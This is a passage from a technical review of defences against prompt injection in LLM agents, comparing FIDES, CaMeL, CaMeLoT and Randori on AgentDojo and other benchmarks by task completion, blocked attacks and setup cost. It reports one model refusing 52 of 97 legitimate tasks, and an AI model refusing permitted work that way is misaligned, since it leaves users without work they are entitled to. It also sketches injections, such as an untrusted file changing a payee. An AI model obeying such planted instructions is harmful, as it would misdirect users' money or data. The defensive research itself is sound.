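| FIDES, o1 | AgentDojo | Off | Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.0% → 77.6% | −6.4 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | Off | Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% → 60.6% | −23.7 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | On | Ordinary agent with label checks | 41.9% → 50.0% | +8.1 |
| FIDES, o1 | AgentDojo | On | Ordinary agent with label checks | 44.4% → 60.8% | +16.4 |
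| CaMeL, mean of five models | AssetOpsBench | Off | No CaMeL | 79.5% → 57.9% | −21.6 |
| CaMeL, mean of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | Off | No CaMeL | 88.0% → 74.6% | −13.4 |
| CaMeL, mean of five models | MultiAgentDojo | Off | No CaMeL | 67.6% → 44.1% | −23.5 |
| CaMeL, two models | AgentDojo, banking only | On | CaMeL with policies off | Roughly halved, to 37.5% | Not given here |
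| Randori, three models | AgentDojo, banking only | On | CaMeL with policies off | About the same | Near zero |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | AgentDojo | On | Nothing | 50.5% (49 of 97) | None to report |

Costa and colleagues write that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, but 6.3% fewer than a basic planner with checks off. These figures are percentage points, averaged over the four AgentDojo suites. With GPT-4o, the basic planner completes 41.9% of tasks and FIDES completes 50%, a relative gain of 19%.

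The two gains also have a different baseline from the losses. The ordinary agent in those rows had label checks too, which had already cut its completed tasks by about half. The gains therefore show that FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent when both have label checks, but not that a protected agent completes more than an unprotected one.

Comparisons within one paper are the most reliable. The 6.4-point loss for FIDES and the 21.6-point loss for CaMeL both come from runs without policies, but those runs used different models, tasks and numbers of agents. The last row reports how many tasks CaMeL completed but has no unprotected baseline, so readers can't calculate the loss from it.

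### The full loss with FIDES

The four FIDES rows are easier to read side by side:

| Model | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Replacing an unprotected agent with a fully enforced FIDES lowers the score by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1, the difference between the first and last scores. The paper calls the loss "modest", which better describes the 6.4-point figure. But FIDES gives no guarantee with its checks off. In that mode, it let 21 injections through with GPT-4o, about as many as a simple defence that asks the model to discard unneeded tools before starting.

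These averages give the 16 banking tasks as much weight as the 40 Workspace tasks. If every task counts equally, the loss with o1 shrinks to about 3 points with checks off and 19 with checks on. With o1 and checks off, FIDES scored higher than the ordinary agent in Workspace (77.5% against 70%), though its score there varied by about six points between runs.

Travel is the only suite where the ordinary agent did better than FIDES when both had policy checks. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed 73% of the tasks and FIDES completed 41%. Hiding untrusted text in variables brought little benefit because many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read such text. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With o1, the gap fell to seven percentage points.

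Costa and colleagues' further claim that FIDES with o1 approaches the score of a perfect planner holds for two of the four suites, Banking and Slack. By their classification of the tasks, a perfect planner under these policies should complete at least 56% of Banking and 57% of Slack, and FIDES with o1 scored 56% and 54%. In Workspace and Travel, a perfect planner should complete at least 95% and 90%, but FIDES with o1 scored 64.5% and 68%. A better model could gain a lot in Workspace and Travel, but probably not in Banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on untrusted content.

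The ordinary GPT-4o agent still completed more tasks than FIDES with checks when every run contained planted instructions, although the gap narrowed. Its average completion rate fell from 84% to 72%, while that of FIDES stayed at about 50%. The argument for using FIDES is that it prevents harm, which this score doesn't measure.

### CaMeL with five models

Peters-Gill and colleagues had cooperating agents attempt the same tasks with and without CaMeL. In the CaMeL version, each agent ran CaMeL separately:

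| Model | AssetOpsBench, without → with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

The 13.4-point mean loss for the two strongest models on AssetOpsBench averages a 5.4-point loss for GPT-5.5 and a 21.4-point loss for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The paper argues that stronger models cope better with CaMeL's restrictions. This seems true of GPT-5.5 and of FIDES with o1, but Fable 5 is a large exception on AssetOpsBench.

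Measuring losses in points can also make a weak model look resilient. Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points on MultiAgentDojo, about the same as GPT-5.5, but it completed far fewer tasks without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL reduced the number of tasks Flash-Lite completed by half, compared with about a sixth for GPT-5.5.

### Why leaving policies off flatters the score

The policies were off, so all of the losses in that table come from committing to a plan early and hiding data from the planner. Without policies, CaMeL can pay a bill using the account number in an untrusted file, and the benchmark counts the task as complete. The score without policies therefore includes tasks completed in a way that lets an attacker change the payee.

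In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL with policies on completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with each of the two models they tried. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed the same share, 6 of 16 banking tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the FIDES paper, the ordinary agent with label checks also completed 37.5% of banking tasks with both GPT-4o and o1.

Five models in three studies got the same score, which suggests that the policies limited the score, not the models. Only a task-by-task comparison could confirm that they all completed the same six tasks.

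FIDES scored higher in banking, at 52.5% with GPT-4o and 56.2% with o1. But its payment policy checks only the label on the call, so it can send money to an account number that came from an untrusted file. Some of its advantage probably comes from this looser rule. "Policies on" means a different level of protection in each paper, so a fair comparison would have to run every system under the same rules.

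The attack-free run by Nikolaou and colleagues separates refusals from bad plans. For CaMeL, the results work out as follows:

| Suite | Completed | Refused by a policy | Plan didn't do what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Slack | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 26 | 22 |

The researchers expect stronger planning models to fix many of the 22 bad plans, about half of which were in Travel. A stronger model could avoid one of the 26 refusals only by finding a permitted way to do the task, and some banking and Slack tasks have none. CaMeLoT, which checks plans before they run, also blocked 17 of the 26.

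Other systems show a similar drop in completed tasks when their policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, their name for the Haskell system by Zhou and colleagues. It completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the latter conditions.

Randori avoided most of this loss. With enforcement always on, it completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies, even though its language was in no model's training data and has no built-in error handling. The difference comes largely from endorsement, which three of the 16 tasks require. Randori's score dropped notably without it. In exchange, Randori allowed the two successful attacks described earlier, whereas CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

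### What the benchmarks can't measure

None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 in MultiAgentDojo succeeded, even without a defence, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL improves the model's security. It shows only the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL, which was 13 points.

Stock attacks don't show how the model would fare against new ones, so that conclusion would be wrong. A useful test needs attacks that sometimes work on the unprotected agent, or a simulated hijack like the one Zhou and colleagues used.

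The banking reruns have a milder form of the same problem. With MiMo-v2.5 as the model and policies turned off, CaMeL resisted 138 of the 141 attacks that the plan alone might not have stopped. The policies could therefore prevent at most three more attacks, but they had a large effect on legitimate tasks.

Claude Fable 5's scores are even harder to interpret because it refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that features of the benchmark resemble an attack closely enough to trigger the model's safety training. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL lowered completion from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of only three tasks. But the model passed 67 of all 97 tasks without CaMeL, so about half of the refused tasks must have counted as complete in that configuration. The reason is unclear, but the model may have refused in some configurations and not others,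 or acted first and refused afterwards. Neither the 15.5-point loss on all tasks nor the 6.7-point loss on the smaller set therefore isolates CaMeL's effect on task completion.

The scoring of legitimate tasks also has flaws, which give heavily restricted agents a few extra points. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill like last month's but doesn't give the details, and an agent that can't read the transactions passes by doing nothing. In another, the agent has to find the price of a New Year's gift. The variable-passing agent couldn't see any descriptions, but it found a single payment on 1 January and guessed correctly.

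AssetOpsBench uses a language model as judge. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 29 of its 141 tasks were impossible, for example because the requested readings didn't exist. On those tasks, the judge was in effect grading how each agent reported the failure. The researchers removed them, which seems sensible, and they treat 29 as the minimum number of impossible tasks.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. A single banking task changes that suite's score by more than six points. Garby and colleagues also count only finished runs in their tests of CaMeL under attack. Many runs never finished, and in one case only about a third of the planned total did.

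### Model calls, tokens and delay

Hiding data from the planner adds model calls, because the planner has to query a quarantined model about the data instead of reading it directly. In the FIDES paper's hotel example, the agent uses seven planner calls to fetch the reviews, send three queries to the quarantined model, inspect one answer, make the reservation and write a reply. The quarantined model's three answers bring the total to ten model calls. An ordinary agent could fetch the reviews, book the room and reply in three.

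Costa and colleagues acknowledge that these extra turns add delay and tokens, but they don't measure either, and they did not try to optimise the design. The planner sends one question at a time, and its instructions forbid combining two in one query. It also makes one tool call at a time, although current models can issue several at once. Batching questions and running calls in parallel would probably recover some of the lost time.

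CaMeL can need fewer model calls than an ordinary agent. In the Bob example, the planner writes one program and the quarantined model reads the channel once, so two calls can be enough. An ordinary agent calls its model once to read the channel, once to send the note and once to reply, and each call includes the whole conversation so far.

However, CaMeL also adds computation, because its planner has to write a full program, its prompt includes the return format of every tool, and a failed program requires another round of planning. The number of calls alone is therefore not enough to determine which design uses less computation, and a comparison would require token counts and running times measured on the same tasks.

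CaMeLoT's early check could save some of this effort, although each plan it blocked by mistake would need at least one more attempt. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that checking a plan takes far less work than running it and that a false alarm often requires a single round of repair. Both claims are plausible, but the team reports no token counts and had switched off plan repair for policy violations in this test.

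Repeated attempts can cost more than any of these overheads. The screen-operating agent's designers allowed it up to five attempts at each task, and a company that did the same would pay for each attempt the agent made.

### Labels, policies and documentation

Somebody also has to prepare the tools. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies that CaMeL needs for the AgentDojo tools that change something, and 46 rules for labelling the results of the other tools. That is a lot for four simulated environments, and the return formats also have to be documented.

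FIDES's three general policies reduce this work, but a developer still has to choose the right one for each tool and label the data. Costa and colleagues labelled it with wrapper functions, which call a tool and label what it returns. Some wrappers, such as one that labels each item in a list, worked for many tools.

They could keep the labelling simple because AgentDojo's data is simple. They labelled each top-level field of a record separately but gave a nested record a single label. A company's customer files could need finer labels. Their rule for deciding who may read an email also ignores anyone it was later shared with, so the agent could refuse to send it to someone who had already seen it.

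Setting up FIDES also involves writing instructions for its planner on how variable names work, when to query the quarantined model and when to inspect an answer. The researchers wrote these by hand and refined them on Workspace tasks with GPT-4o, then reused them for the other suites and for o1. The instructions therefore carry over to some extent, but the Workspace results may have benefited from the tuning.

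Randori puts more of the work in its tools. Each sensitive tool needs its own label checks, and the planner needs a mock version of the environment for its trial runs. CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of tool calls to CaMeL. It also needs a list of every tool's argument names so that the rules apply however the planner writes a call.

Most of this setup work comes before the agent does anything useful, but some continues afterwards, because each new field in a tool's result needs a label and each new tool needs a policy. That should be manageable for a bank with a dozen stable tools, but it would be much more work for a general assistant that connects to whatever services its users choose.

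### What developers can use

FIDES has come closest to a product. Microsoft offers it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, but this version lacks the typed answers of the research design.

Google has released CaMeL as research code. Nikolaou and colleagues extended that code to build CaMeLoT, which they also published. Peters-Gill and colleagues have released multi-CaMeL and MultiAgentDojo, and Garby and colleagues offer their interpreter and proofs on request. Developers can study or adapt all of these, but published code doesn't come with the support, monitoring and maintained tool policies that a company would expect from a product.

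Simpler parts of the approach may reach products sooner. Nikolaou and colleagues report that Amazon recently added support, through a project called Dogwood, for rules about the order of events, but they couldn't tell how Amazon's existing reasoning checks use these rules. Rules about order alone wouldn't stop the false address for Bob.
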